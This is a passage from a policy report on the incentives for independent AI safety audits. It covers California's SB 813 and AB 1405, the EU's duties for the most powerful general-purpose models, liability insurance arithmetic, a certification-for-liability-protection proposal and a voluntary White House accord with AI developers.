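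No audit has taken place under the law, so there is no evidence yet that audits will get cheaper. If prices do fall, the cause could be less careful auditing rather than greater efficiency, since developers choose and pay their auditors.

### California's registered auditors and Europe's duties

California's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" to audit AI developers. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but their pay can't depend on the result. No developer has to use one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presented it as a "voluntary flexible framework", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

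A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

These laws could make audits more trustworthy, much as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's tests helped early buyers of solar modules, but they create little demand on their own. The strongest incentive in SB 813 is that a company that is sued can cite an audit as evidence, though the court doesn't have to treat it as decisive. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created advanced standards for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. That would have been closer to China's Top Runner programme, which reserved a market for better solar modules.

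The European Union requires more than Illinois. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The rules generally presume that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large developer risks a far larger fine than in Illinois. But a company can do much of the testing itself, which creates less business for outside evaluators, and its competitors may never learn what it discovers.

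### Liability insurance

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards without a subsidy. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm for which it would be liable. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer that adds 20% for its costs and profit would charge $12 million. If a safeguard halves the risk, the premium falls by $6 million, so the developer should be willing to pay up to that much each year for the safeguard. Better safeguards would earn larger discounts, but the possible savings from further safeguards would shrink as the risk fell.

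Insurance can create demand for safer AI only if insurers can tell how much a safeguard reduces risk. Car insurers can estimate this from millions of accidents, but AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe that matters most here. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they didn't trust their own estimates.

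Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5% of it, so it has too little reason to buy insurance or spend money on safety. Nuclear power has the same problem. American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it also limits their liability, which shifts part of the risk to the public.

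*Liability for misuse of models* describes a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball to protect certified developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. Certification would be voluntary. Private bodies licensed by the government would set safety standards and audit the developers about once a year. The protection could be worth far more to developers than a compute credit, so it might create strong demand for audits. But it rewards developers for holding a certificate, so they would have good reason to look for the least demanding certifier. If the standards turned out to be weak, victims of misuse would bear the losses.

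### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms resemble those of the Illinois law, and it covers most of the same companies, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

This difference matters to firms that sell audits. A battery maker could borrow money for a factory because carmakers faced fines if they sold too few electric cars. An auditing firm that needs to train 50 specialists before 2028 can show its bank the Illinois law, which guarantees a few potential customers each year unless the legislature repeals it or Congress overrides it. The accord gives a bank less assurance, because those customers can leave it whenever an audit becomes expensive or embarrassing.
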